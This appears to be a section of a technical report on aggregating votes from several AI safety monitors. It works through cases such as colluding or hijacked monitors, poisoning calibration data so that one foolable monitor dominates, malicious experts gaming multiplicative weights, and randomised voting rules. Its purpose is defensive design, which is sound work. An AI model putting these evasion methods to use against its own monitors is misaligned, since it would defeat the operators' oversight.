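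$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{mean}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\text{median}) \approx \frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{N}.$$

The median therefore has $2/\pi$, or 64%, of the mean's precision, so a median of 100 scores is about as precise as a mean of 64. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, where monitors collect evidence until they are confident enough to raise an alarm, detection takes 57% longer with the median than with the mean.

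The loss is smaller for a handful of members. The table gives the exact values for five scores under the same assumptions.

| Rule for five scores | Corrupted members tolerated | Precision relative to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 100% |
| Trimmed mean, one score off each end | 1 | 88% |
| Median | 2 | 70% |

The trimmed mean is enough for an operator who expects at most one hijacked monitor, and it loses only 12% in precision. The median would lose more precision than necessary.

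We can infer little from these figures about monitors whose errors are not normally distributed. If honest scores sometimes fall very far from the truth, a median can be more precise than a mean even without an attacker. If the errors are skewed, the median can be systematically wrong. Karimireddy and colleagues give the example of a distribution whose mean is 1.5 and whose median is about 1.26, and more data would not close that gap.

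The problem also appears in *distributed training*, where many computers each compute an update to a shared model and a server combines the updates. In one experiment, the training data were images of handwritten digits, with half of the images from one class, a quarter from another, and so on. Most updates concerned the two most common classes, so median-like rules treated the rest as outliers. The resulting model learned only those two of the ten classes, although none of the computers was compromised.

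Safety monitors have the same problem whenever one of them detects something the others miss. In the first section, only the probe gave the disguised request a high score. Taking the median score would protect the operator from a compromised probe, but it would also discard the only correct alarm. Nagaraj and Lee describe this as a direct conflict between diversity and robustness, because the reports that look most informative are also the ones an adversary would forge.

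### Small coordinated shifts

Checking for outlying scores can miss members who collude to shift a median, because extreme false scores shift it no further than moderate ones. Suppose 20% of a large group collude to lower the median, and the honest members' scores follow a normal distribution. The new median is the score that 37.5% of honest members fall below, which is 0.32 standard deviations under the old one. The colluders can cause this shift with any scores below the new median, including ones that look ordinary. If 40% collude, the shift is 0.97 standard deviations.

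*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack on distributed training in which colluding computers all send the same slightly shifted value. The shift is small enough that some honest values lie further out in the same direction, which puts the colluders' value in the middle of the sorted list. Earlier research had assumed that a malicious computer must send values far from the average to do harm. The colluders do not need to see the honest updates, because they can estimate the normal spread from their own.

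Baruch and colleagues give an example in which 24 of 50 computers collude and need two honest ones on their side for a majority. They calculate that the colluders can shift their value by 1.75 standard deviations. The true figure is closer to 1.4, because the two must come from the 26 honest computers, not from all 50, but a value 1.4 standard deviations from the average is still unremarkable.

With 20% of the computers corrupt, the attack reduced an image classifier's accuracy by 50%. It also planted *backdoors*, hidden patterns that make a model give an answer of the attacker's choice, without reducing accuracy on other images. It worked against trimmed means and two rules designed for this setting. One picks the update closest to its neighbours, and the other combines that selection with trimming.

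These results overstate the danger to a vote among monitors in two ways. First, training repeats the shift over many rounds and the damage accumulates, but each monitoring verdict is made separately, so a shift of 0.32 standard deviations can change the verdict only on items already close to the threshold. Second, a model update contains millions of numbers, while a monitor sends a single score. Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, explain that the guarantees for medians and trimmed means weaken with the square root of the number of values in each update.

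Lee and colleagues propose a rule for long lists of numbers whose guarantee does not weaken in this way. It repeatedly finds the direction in which the updates vary most and removes the updates that lie far out in that direction. The rule defeated the ten attacks they tried and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points when there was no attack. Their proof holds when up to about 8% of the updates are corrupted, though the rule still worked at 20% in tests. They concede that an attack which barely biases each step might still succeed.

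Karimireddy and colleagues responded to Baruch and colleagues' attack by using each member's history. They proved that any rule that treats each round's reports as an anonymous batch keeps some error however long training lasts, because small shifts can always be concealed in one round's noise. The error grows with the share of corrupted members and with the variance of honest ones. In their defence, the server limits how far any report can be from its current estimate before averaging, and each computer sends a running average of its own updates instead of the latest one, which shrinks random noise but not a consistent shift. Accuracy still fell sharply under the attack until they added the running averages to the limit.

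The same arithmetic applies to a monitor. Suppose the difference between its score and the other members' average normally has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker lowers its score by 1 on every item. No single score looks odd, but over 100 items the average difference has a standard error of only 0.1, so the shift is ten standard errors from zero and easy to see.

A monitor's history can expose it as compromised only if it often gives false scores. In distributed training, a corrupt computer must keep sending false results to have an effect, and Karimireddy and colleagues assume that the same computers stay corrupt throughout. If the set of corrupt computers could change every round, their lower bound would apply to every method, including theirs. An attacker who hijacks a monitor may need false scores on only a hundred requests in a million, which moves the monitor's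 long-run average by a ten-thousandth of a standard deviation. The aggregator would then need a history of scores on the right kind of request, such as harmful test requests that the operator mixes into the traffic and that the attacker cannot distinguish from real ones. If the aggregator weights monitors by their history, the attacker can also try to corrupt that history.

### When the honest members are misled too

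All these theorems count the corrupted members and assume that the attack leaves the others as accurate as before. Hijacking a monitor fits that assumption, but rewriting a request does not, because the honest monitors also read the rewritten text.

Lamport and colleagues described a similar limit. A majority vote among computers is reliable only if all the working ones receive the same input. The algorithms in their paper can ensure this, but if the input is meaningless, the computers will agree on a meaningless result. Lamport and colleagues therefore recommend several separate input devices for anything important, such as more than one radar in a missile defence system. Text monitors have no equivalent safeguard, because their only source of input is the person who may be attacking.

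The two kinds of attack also reinforce each other. In a majority vote of five independent monitors, for example, a rewrite might lower the share of harmful items each monitor catches from 90% to 60%.

| Attack | Harmful items detected |
|---|---|
| None | 99.1% |
| One monitor hijacked | 94.8% |
| Request rewritten | 68.3% |
| Both | 47.5% |

The hijacked monitor lowers detection by 4 points on ordinary harmful requests and by 21 points on rewritten ones. The drop is larger on rewritten requests because the remaining monitors no longer have correct votes to spare. Correlated misses could lower detection further. When applying the $2f+1$ rule to such an attack, an operator has to count in $f$ every honest monitor that misses the rewritten request. Five monitors tolerate two failures, so a rewrite that gets past three text guards defeats the vote even if no monitor is hijacked.

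## Corrupting the data from which the weights are learned

The last section treated a vote's weights as given and counted how many hijacked monitors the vote could tolerate. An attacker who can influence the data from which the weights are learned may not need to hijack any monitors. If corrupted data lead the operator to rely on a monitor that the attacker can fool, the attacker only needs to fool that monitor.

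An attacker can poison the labelled data that the operator uses to fit the weights or choose the threshold. If the system keeps adjusting the weights in service according to each monitor's record, an attacker who has compromised a monitor can also let it build a good record and then exploit the weight it has gained.

### Nineteen planted items

An aggregator has only a few weights, so operators can fit it to far less data than the monitors need. Le and colleagues, for example, chose the weights for their panel of judges using 159 attacks. An attacker who plants a few items in a set that small can change the learned weights.

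Suppose an operator estimates the accuracy of the five monitors from 200 labelled items. Monitor A is right on 180 of them and each of the others on 140. An attacker then contributes 19 items that A classifies correctly and the other four get wrong. A's estimated accuracy rises from 90% to 90.9%, and the others' falls from 70% to 63.9%. A's log-odds weight is now 2.298, more than the other four weights combined (2.289), so A's vote alone determines every verdict.

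The operator would have trouble noticing the attack, because accuracy on ordinary items falls only from 91.7% to 90.0%. Checking the labels would not reveal it either, because all 19 planted items can be correctly labelled. But the new rule catches none of the harmful requests that fool A, while the old rule caught 24% of them. With 20,000 labelled items instead of 200, the attacker would have to plant about 1,900.

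The threshold can be even easier to move. Suppose an aggregator's scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless items and on 3 for harmful ones. The operator sets the threshold to flag 1% of a set of 1,000 harmless items, which puts it at about 2.3, and the aggregator detects 75% of harmful items. An attacker then adds ten high-scoring harmful items to this set, labelled "harmless". These ten account for all the false alarms that the 1% limit allows, so the threshold has to rise above the score of every truly harmless item, to about 3.2, and detection falls to 42%.

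This could happen without anyone tampering with a label if the operator calibrates on ordinary traffic and assumes it is all harmless. An attacker would need to send about 1% of the sampled traffic, or about 0.1% if the target false positive rate is 0.1%. But so few items determine the threshold that someone can read them all before the operator adopts it.

Sprejer and colleagues measured how bad labels affected their learned aggregators by replacing some of the simulated raters with biased ones. When 30% of raters made random errors of about three points on a ten-point scale, the aggregators still explained more than 50% of the variation in ratings, compared with about 58% on clean labels. Raters who consistently scored too high or too low, or who avoided the ends of the scale, did more damage. When half of the raters were biased in these ways, the aggregators explained less than 40% of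 the variation, while a plain average of the judges, which needs no training, explained 50%.

Part of that loss probably comes from predictions that are all shifted or squeezed together, which an operator could correct for by resetting the threshold. On the other hand, no attacker designed these biases. A plain average has no labels to corrupt, but when the researchers biased the judges instead of the raters, its score dropped by up to 40%, while the learned aggregators stayed fairly stable.

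### An expert who chooses when to lie

Updating weights in service is attractive because a monitor that starts to fail loses influence without anyone refitting the aggregator. The standard method is the *multiplicative weights* rule. It gives each expert (here, each monitor) a share $p_i$ of the total weight and predicts with the weighted average of their yes-or-no answers. Once the truth is known, it multiplies the weight of every expert who was wrong by a penalty factor $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, and rescales the weights to add up to 1:

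$$p_i \leftarrow \frac{p_i\,\epsilon^{m_i}}{\sum_j p_j\,\epsilon^{m_j}}, \qquad m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if expert } i \text{ was wrong} \\ 0 & \text{if expert } i \text{ was right.} \end{cases}$$

The loss in each round is the share of the weight that was on the wrong answer.

*Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2020) analyses this rule with two experts: an honest one that is right with probability $\mu$, and a malicious one that knows the truth in every round and tries to maximise the total loss. If the malicious expert must fix its schedule of lies in advance, lying in every round is close to optimal in a long game. Its weight then shrinks towards zero, and the long-run loss per round is $1-\mu$, the same as if the honest expert worked alone.

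A malicious expert can do more damage if it can observe its own weight. Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020), in *Malicious Experts Versus the Multiplicative Weights Algorithm in Online Prediction*, proved that an expert who decides in each round whether to lie can keep the long-run loss above $1-\mu$, but not above $1-\mu^2$. The lower bound comes from a strategy in which the expert lies when its weight is $\rho$ and tells the truth when its weight is $g(\rho)$, the level to which an exposed lie reduces it.

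With $\mu = 0.8$, $\epsilon = 0.5$ and equal starting weights, the malicious expert's weight falls from 1/2 to 1/3 when it lies and the honest expert is right. It then tells the truth until the honest expert makes a mistake, which brings both weights back to 1/2.

| Malicious expert's weight | Share of rounds | What it does | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 20% | Lies | $0.2 + 0.8 \times \tfrac12 = 0.600$ |
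| 1/3 | 80% | Tells the truth | $0.2 \times \tfrac23 = 0.133$ |

The average is $0.2 \times 0.600 + 0.8 \times 0.133 = 0.227$, which agrees with Bayraktar and colleagues' general formula:

$$1-\mu+\mu(1-\mu)\,[\rho-g(\rho)] = 0.2 + 0.16 \times \tfrac16 = 0.227.$$

The malicious expert can raise the loss from 0.2 to at least 0.227, but no higher than 0.36. The rule still gives a good deal of protection, since an expert who always lied would cause a loss of 0.6 if both weights were fixed at one half.

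Harsher penalties make this strategy more damaging. The table lists the long-run loss it causes for three penalty factors, and the total extra loss that an expert who always lies can cause before its weight vanishes.

| Penalty factor $\epsilon$ | Long-run loss from the adaptive strategy | Total extra loss from constant lying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (mild) | 0.204 | 6.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.227 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 (harsh) | 0.265 | 0.6 |

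A rule that penalizes mistakes heavily quickly removes a constant liar's influence, but it also takes away most of the honest expert's weight after a single mistake, which benefits the adaptive expert.

Bayraktar and colleagues' remedy is to start with a harsh penalty and make it milder over time. In round $t$ the penalty factor is $e^{-\eta_t}$, with $\eta_t = \sqrt{8 \ln 2 / t}$. The factor is 0.09 in the first round, 0.79 in the hundredth and 0.98 in the ten-thousandth. They proved that the long-run loss then returns to $1-\mu$, whatever the malicious expert does.

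The guarantee concerns an average over a very long game. Over 10,000 rounds, the bound allows an excess loss of 118, equivalent to 118 completely wrong answers. An attacker who cares about only a hundred harmful requests could get all of them through without violating the bound. Because later penalties are mild, the rule also reacts slowly if someone hijacks a monitor after a long period of accurate reports. A monitor with half of the total weight after 10,000 rounds would keep more than a tenth of the total until the system had exposed over 90 of its false reports.

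### Missed items leave no record

These results assume that the correct label becomes available after every round, which often does not happen with safety monitors. Reviewers may check the items that the system flags, but a harmful request that gets through may never receive a label.

A compromised monitor is then not penalized for a false "safe" vote that succeeds. Suppose someone hijacks A in the five-monitor example and has it vote "safe" on harmful requests. Reviewers see such a request only if all four other monitors flag it, which happens 24% of the time. The other 76% of A's false votes are never recorded as errors. If A's weight grows to more than four times that of each other monitor, reviewers see none of its false votes. The more weight a compromised monitor gains, the less evidence the operator collects against it. Honest monitors, meanwhile, get no credit for correct alarms that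 the others outvote.

Overall accuracy is also the wrong thing to reward. If one item in a thousand is harmful, a monitor that votes "safe" on everything is right 99.9% of the time, and its log-odds weight would be 6.9, three times A's. The operator therefore has to track detection and false alarms separately. Etesami and colleagues proved that a malicious expert with no information about the truth can do no better than guess at random. Their result allows for any sequence of outcomes, whereas someone attacking a monitoring system knows that nearly all traffic is harmless and which of the harmful requests are their own.

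### Trust earned on easy items

An operator without labels may use the monitors' agreement in their place. Companies that pay crowds of online workers to label data have long done something similar. A common method, the *Dawid–Skene model*, estimates the true labels from the workers' answers, then uses those labels to estimate how often each worker is right. It then re-estimates the labels, giving more weight to the more reliable workers, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

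*Attack under Disguise* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2018) showed how malicious workers can exploit reliability scores. The workers earn a high score by agreeing with everyone else on items whose labels they are unlikely to overturn, then use that score to change the labels of more vulnerable items. In one dataset, 64 workers had judged whether the smiles in 2,134 photographs were genuine. When 27% of the workers were malicious, nearly half of the final labels flipped. Two malicious workers, labelling 250 photographs each, flipped more than 10%. Workers who contradicted the others every time achieved very little, because the model soon gave them low scores.

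The attacker in these tests knew every honest worker's answers. In a collection of tweets, the attack flipped at most about 2% of the labels. Each tweet had 20 answers, while each photograph had about eight, so collecting more answers per item may help protect against the attack, although the two datasets differed in other ways.

Numerical scores have the same weakness. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, attacked a method that gives worker $u$ the weight

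$$w_u = \ln\frac{\text{total distance of all workers}}{\text{distance of worker } u},$$

where a worker's distance is the sum of the squared gaps between their scores and the final values. In one test, workers rated the emotion in short texts from −100 to 100. With 10% malicious workers, the average squared error reached 93.69, a typical shift of about ten points. The malicious workers gave up on targets that they had little chance of moving, and this kept their distances small. When they made up 20% of the crowd, they ended up with higher weights than the honest workers.

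An attacker can join a crowd of workers much more easily than a panel of monitors, because the operator chooses the monitors. But if the operator fits the aggregator to labels bought from a crowd, these attacks apply directly to those labels.

### Agreement among language models

Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks*, tested trust weights on models that evaluate other models. They studied networks in which independent computers answer users' requests, others score the answers from 0 to 10, and payment depends on the combined score. After each round, an evaluator's weight changes according to

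$$w \leftarrow w\,[1 + \lambda(0.5 - d)],$$

where $d$ is the gap between its score and the combined score, divided by ten, and $\lambda$ sets the speed. The weight cannot leave a fixed range.

In simulations with five evaluators, the trust weights made almost no difference. The table shows how much the average payment for answers changed when 80% of the evaluators were malicious.

| What the malicious evaluators did | Plain average | Trust weights | Median |
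|---|---|---|---|
| Added random noise | −1.1% | −1.1% | −0.5% |
| Made occasional large errors | −2.2% | −2.2% | −0.8% |
| Lowered every score | −52.1% | −52.2% | −57.2% |
| Raised every score | +39.3% | +39.4% | +44.9% |

The update rule was too lenient. An evaluator lost weight only if its score was more than five points from the combined score, but without an attack the average gap was between 0.9 and 2.1 points, so many weights could rise to the maximum and become equal. One evaluator tended to give better answers lower scores, with a correlation of −0.49 between its scores and a measure of answer quality. Its average gap was only 2.1 points, so the rule would have raised its weight too.

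Tian and colleagues also point to a feedback loop, because the weights help determine the combined score that the system uses to judge the evaluators. A median needs no such record, and with no attacker its correlation with answer quality was 0.75, compared with 0.58 for the plain average. *RoPoLL* notes that a corrupted majority can imitate any result, so no rule could be expected to withstand the last two attacks in the table.

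Weights based on agreement can work well when nobody is attacking. *AGORA* (2026) describes a method that infers each judge's reliability from the judges' scores alone. Over 100 random panels, the method matched human ratings better than a plain average and other standard methods did. However, the weights inherit any bias that all the judges share.

Shared errors can even reverse the ranking of the monitors. In an earlier example, an attack makes the four weaker monitors fail on the same items. These four then always vote together and form the majority, so each agrees with it every time. Monitor A agrees with it only 66% of the time ($0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.3$) and would get the smallest weight, although it is the most accurate of the five. An attacker whose rewrites fool the other four together would therefore also train the aggregator to give less weight to the one monitor that catches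 them.

### Protecting the weights

The most direct defence is a *trusted calibration set*, whose items and labels come only from sources that outsiders cannot influence. The set need not be large, since 200 harmful items are enough to estimate a detection rate of 90% to within about four percentage points, though only for the kinds of attack in the set. Tian and colleagues similarly suggest giving networks of evaluators occasional tasks with better supervision, so that trust in the evaluators no longer depends only on their agreement with each other.

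An operator who also needs data from less trustworthy sources can refit the aggregator repeatedly, leaving out one contributor's items each time. In the example with 19 planted items, leaving them out would reduce A's weight from just over 4 times to 2.6 times each of the others', which would give the operator a reason to investigate who sent them. An attacker can make this harder by splitting the items among several accounts.

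Fang and colleagues tested a related defence that removes the workers with the most influence on the results. It did better than their alternative, which groups workers by their answers, takes a weighted average in each group and uses the median of those averages. But unlike the grouping method, the removal method requires the number of malicious workers as an input. The grouping method weakened as that number grew. With 30% malicious workers, its average squared error on temperature forecasts was 14.57, which means a typical error of nearly four degrees.

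Limits on the size of updates mainly slow an attacker down. If A's weight can grow by at most 10% a week relative to the others', a patient attacker could still raise it from 2.6 times theirs to more than four times in five weeks. The operator should therefore measure each change against the last version that a person reviewed, not the previous week's.

Another option is to run a new monitor for a trial period in which its votes do not count. An attacker can behave well until the trial ends, so what earns credit matters more than how long the trial lasts. In Miao and colleagues' study, malicious workers built their reputations on items that were never in doubt. Multiplicative weights avoid this problem because the experts' relative weights change only when the experts disagree. Keeping separate records for separate kinds of request would also help, since a monitor could not earn trust on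 coding questions and then use that trust on questions about weapons.

None of this supplies the missing labels for harmful items that got through. Random audits can. If the system sends item $t$ to a human reviewer with a known probability $\pi_t$, the operator can estimate the share of harmful items among all $n$ items as

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{R_t}{\pi_t}\,Y_t,$$

where $R_t$ is 1 if a reviewer sees the item and 0 otherwise, and $Y_t$ is 1 if the item is harmful and 0 if not. An item with a one-in-a-hundred chance of review stands for a hundred items.

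*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines this correction with the scores of LLM judges to get more precise estimates. The result is valid even if every judge is biased and they all fail together, because its validity depends on the audit probabilities and not on the judges' accuracy. The operator can also check the estimate after every label and stop at any point. On a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, the method needed about 870 human labels to produce an interval 0.10 wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method.

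Missed attacks are much rarer than preferences. If one in a thousand passed items is harmful, 870 random audits will find fewer than one on average. Gao and colleagues' method makes better use of reviewers by auditing items more often when the human label is hard to predict, while keeping a minimum chance of review for every item. For monitors, this would probably mean more audits of items on which they disagree. A request that every monitor scores low would have only the minimum chance, perhaps 0.1%.

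That one request would then count as a thousand in the estimate, so an operator who uses audit results to update the weights still needs to limit each update. The method also assumes that items keep coming from the same distribution, so when an attacker changes tactics, earlier audits become a poor guide to which monitors to trust.

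## Hiding or randomising the weights

An attacker who knows an aggregator's weights and thresholds can work out which monitors to fool to get past it with the least effort. An operator can try to prevent this by keeping the weights and thresholds secret, or make knowing them less useful by choosing at random among several aggregation rules.

### Secrecy as one measure among many

In the nineteenth century, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military communication system should stay secure even if the enemy knows its design. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) applies this to machine learning and advises researchers to assume that the attacker knows how a defence works. A randomised defence can meet this standard if it still works when the attacker knows the probability of each outcome. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) notes that Kerckhoffs warned against secrecy as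 the main protection, so secrecy can still be one measure among many.

*Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) disputes the principle that security should not depend on secrecy, arguing that letting attackers probe a system freely gives them an advantage. Secrecy can make attacks harder. In Biggio and colleagues' word-based spam filters, attackers who knew nothing about the weights had to change far more words than those who knew how the words ranked by weight, but a rough idea of the ranking removed most of that protection. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) similarly concludes that a closed design makes attacks harder but does not stop an adaptive attacker.

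Cryptographers publish the algorithm and keep secret only a key, which they can replace if it leaks. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) proposes the same approach for classifiers, with a secret block inside a system whose design is public. An aggregator's weights would make a poor key because they have to classify well, whereas a key can be any random number. An attacker who fits an aggregator to similar data will probably arrive at similar weights. In the five-monitor example there is even less to hide, because changing A's weight relative to the others' produces only three different rules.

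### What published scores reveal

If a service displays the total score of a weighted vote and the attacker can run the same monitors, perhaps because they are public downloads, each item gives the attacker one linear equation in the unknown weights. With five weights and a constant, six items are generally enough to solve for all of them. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, so learning the rule from verdicts takes many more queries and gives the operator more chance to notice the probing.

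Proofpoint's email filter wrote spam scores into the headers of the emails it processed. According to NIST's record of the vulnerability, *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), anyone who collected these scores could build a copycat model and use it to design emails that would score well. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID, 2023) links the case to a talk at the 2019 security conference DerbyCon.

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rates the severity low, at 3.7 out of 10. The copied score was an interim one that did not directly determine which emails were blocked. Most customers also used a newer engine that updated its scoring in real time for each recipient separately, and Proofpoint changed its spam rules every five minutes. These updates make a copy go out of date, although the advisory doesn't measure how well a copied model works against the full system. Proofpoint also told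 customers how to keep the headers out of bounce messages, and how to remove them entirely without making the filter less effective.

Accurate monitors are also easier to copy. *Omni* (Shu, Xia and colleagues, 2020), a study of ensembles for malware and intrusion detection, cites an analysis by Khasawneh and colleagues that bounds the error of an attacker's copy at twice the error rate of the worst member. If every member is wrong on at most 3% of items, an attacker can build a copy with an error rate of at most 6%. Less accurate members would make copying harder but would also make the system worse at monitoring.

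### Drawing the rule at random

An operator who expects the rule to leak can randomise it. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) describes an early version from 2008, in which Biggio and colleagues changed the weights of an ensemble's members at every iteration. This made the ensemble harder to evade in simulated attacks.

The five-monitor example shows how to choose the probability of using each set of weights. The operator runs all five monitors on every item, then picks at random between log-odds weights and equal weights for counting their votes. The attacker knows the probabilities but not the outcome, and has to commit to one rewrite. Suppose a rewrite can fool either A or two of the weaker monitors, with the same effort. The detection rates come from the earlier calculations.

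| Harmful items detected | Attacker fools A | Attacker fools two weaker monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted vote | 24.0% | 81.9% |
| Simple majority | 65.2% | 44.1% |

An operator who always uses the weighted vote can count on only 24.0%, because the attacker will fool A. With a simple majority the attacker will fool two weaker monitors, which leaves 44.1%. If the operator uses the weighted vote with probability $p$, the attacker is indifferent between the two rewrites when

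$$0.240p + 0.652(1-p) = 0.819p + 0.441(1-p).$$

This gives $p = 0.267$ and a detection rate of 54.2%, whichever rewrite the attacker chooses. The operator gains ten percentage points over the better of the two fixed rules. The attacker can also randomise, by fooling A 48% of the time and two weaker monitors otherwise. Detection is then 54.2% whatever odds the operator chooses, so neither side can gain by changing its odds. Game theorists call this a *mixed equilibrium*.

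The operator could instead flag an item whenever either vote would. This fixed rule detects at least 65.2%, but it flags 15.1% of harmless items, compared with 10.3% for the random draw. Fixed rules that treat the four weaker monitors alike and flag less than 15.1% of harmless items can guarantee no more than 44.1% detection. Randomising is useful here because five yes-or-no votes allow so few rules. If the monitors gave scores, the operator could adjust thresholds finely, and a fixed rule might do as well as a random one. Thresholds can also be random, and *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) finds that the optimal defence in its model can take this form.

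### Attackers who also randomise

Perdomo and Singer studied this game for image classifiers in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019). The defender picks one of five classifiers, and the attacker, who knows all five, adds a limited amount of noise to the image. A fixed attack always makes the same change to a given image, while a randomised attack draws from a list of changes. To find the best odds for drawing each change, Perdomo and Singer used the multiplicative weights rule from the last section. In each round they computed the best single change against the current mix of classifiers, then shifted weight towards the classifiers it failed to fool.

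They tested each attack on 100 images that all five classifiers had originally classified correctly. For each image, they scored the attack by the accuracy of the classifier that withstood it best.

| Classifiers | Attack on the average of all five | Fixed attack aimed at the set | Randomised attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, two handwritten digits | 65% | 34% | 15% |
| Linear, three handwritten digits | 55% | 30% | 16.8% |
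| Neural networks, photographs | 55% | 36% | 24.2% |

The last two columns show the best attacks of each kind for the linear classifiers and approximations of them for the neural networks, where finding the best change exactly is impractical.

The randomised attack was no better at fooling the typical classifier. On three digits, mean accuracy across the five classifiers was 12% under the fixed attack and 13.4% under the randomised one. But the randomised attack left the defender no safe choice, whereas the fixed attack often failed against one or two classifiers that a defender who knew the attack could have switched to. An operator who tests every candidate set of weights against one recorded attack can similarly overestimate how well a set will hold up. In the five-monitor game, testing against an attack that always fools A would suggest that a majority vote detects 65.2%, but an attacker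 who adapts to the majority vote cuts this to 44.1%.

The gap between the fixed and randomised attacks was widest, at 19 points, for the linear classifiers on two digits. Perdomo and Singer had hidden a random three quarters of the pixels from each classifier during training, so that they relied on different parts of the image. They had also chosen an intermediate noise limit. There is no gap when the limit is too low for any attack to work, or high enough for a single change to fool all five classifiers.

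Even at the intermediate limit, a single change fooled all five classifiers on 70 of the 100 images. This follows from the 30% in the table, because a fixed change either fools a given classifier or does not. The defender's choice of classifier makes no difference for those 70 images. Over all 100 images, no method of choosing randomly among these classifiers could guarantee an accuracy above about 17%.

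### Members an attacker would not expect

Shu and colleagues designed Omni to keep attackers from studying the models that the defence uses. Omni first searches a very large number of neural network settings, such as layer sizes and learning rates. The researchers assume that the attacker will target the most accurate network found, so Omni combines other networks that are nearly as accurate but have very different settings. An evolutionary search chooses each network's weight in the combination.

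The *Gower distance* measures how different two networks are. It is an average over all their settings and runs from 0 for identical networks to 1. The main tests used a distance of 0.9. The figures below are averages over six attacks on each of five datasets, which covered network intrusions, Android malware and malicious PDF files.

| Defence | Average accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The targeted network alone | 49.6% |
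| Random ensemble | 48.2% |
| Dissimilar networks, equal weights | 62.9% |
| Dissimilar networks, optimised weights (Omni) | 74.8% |

Without an attack, the targeted network's accuracy averaged 93.4%. An ensemble of randomly chosen networks gave no protection, so the gain came from how Omni chose and weighted its members. Accuracy tended to rise with the distance between the members and the targeted network, and at small distances Omni did little better than that network alone.

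The search tuned the weights for accuracy under attack, so some of the last 12 points may come from fitting these particular attacks. More importantly, the attacker targeted a network outside the ensemble. Shu and colleagues say they make no claim about adaptive attackers. Their results show what an operator gains while an attacker studies the wrong model, and this gain could disappear once the attacker learns which models are in the ensemble.

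### The dispute over randomised ensembles

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, studied attackers who know the probability of each classifier being used. They proved that if the attacker is penalised for each change to an input, no fixed classifier is best against every attack, and a random mixture can outperform any fixed one. To build such a mixture, they found the best attack on one network, trained a second to withstand it, and used the second part of the time.

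In their tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the mixture classified 55% of attacked images correctly, compared with 42% for a single network trained on attacked images. Their theory assumed that the attacker did not randomise. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) later proved that when both sides may randomise, the game always has at least an approximate equilibrium.

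The measured gain disappeared under an attack designed for random draws. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, trained pairs of networks by the same method. Under the usual attack, one pair reached 61.1% accuracy and a single network 45.7%. Under the new attack, the pair's accuracy fell to 40.7%. On CIFAR-10, pairs did worse than single networks in all ten comparisons, which covered five network designs and two limits on the attacker.

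The usual attack failed because it raised the average loss of the two networks. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that, for linear classifiers, this is equivalent to attacking a blend of the two, which the defender never uses. The image it produces may fool neither network, even when a different change of the same size would fool one of them every time.

Another of their tests shows that checking whether attacks transfer between members can be misleading. Three networks, trained to have different weaknesses, each correctly classified about 87% of the images altered to fool another. If no change could fool more than one network, a network picked at random from the three would be right two thirds of the time. Against the new attack, it was right 14.9% of the time.

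A year later, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out when a random draw helps. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be two monitors' miss rates when the attacker targets each one alone. Let $r$ be the share of harmful requests for which the attacker can fool either monitor, but not both with the same input. A fair coin toss between the monitors halves the attacker's success on those requests, and the overall miss rate is

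$$\frac{m_1 + m_2 - r}{2}.$$

This is lower than the better monitor's own miss rate only if $r > |m_1 - m_2|$. If the monitors miss 40% and 50% and $r$ is 30%, the coin toss misses 30%. If $r$ is only 5%, it misses 42.5%, so the operator should always use the better monitor. Whenever randomising between two monitors helps, a fair coin is best. The best odds in the five-monitor game were uneven because the attacker there knew only how often each rewrite works, while the attacker here knows what works on every request.

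The condition explains why the 2020 method failed. Its second network had trained only on attacks aimed at the first and could not withstand attacks aimed at itself, so the two networks' miss rates were far apart. Dbouk and Shanbhag's replacement method trains each new network on attacks against the whole mixture, including itself. Accuracy under attack rose from 42.0% with one network to 47.4% with five.

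Drawing a network at random gave only a small gain in robustness. In theory, drawing among five equally robust networks could cut the miss rate to a fifth, but here it fell only from 58% to 53%. The reduction in computation was larger. A random draw among four networks ran one network per image and reached 46.4% accuracy, about the same as the 46.3% from an ensemble that ran all four. For monitors, this reduction applies only if the operator draws a member before running it, because randomising the weights still requires running every member.

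### When the attacker can try again

Each of these games gives the attacker one attempt. In the five-monitor system, a fixed majority vote would always block a request that passes the weighted vote but not the majority vote, while the randomised system lets it through 26.7% of the time. If the operator draws the voting rule again for each attempt, an attacker who sends the request ten times has a 96% chance of getting it through at least once.

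Randomising can therefore make a system weaker unless the operator penalises failed attempts. If the operator suspends an account after one flag, the attacker's chance of success with that request falls back to 26.7% per account. The operator can also draw one set of weights per account and keep it for a week, so that resending the same request doesn't help. But attackers can open more accounts, and a week gives them time to learn the weights.

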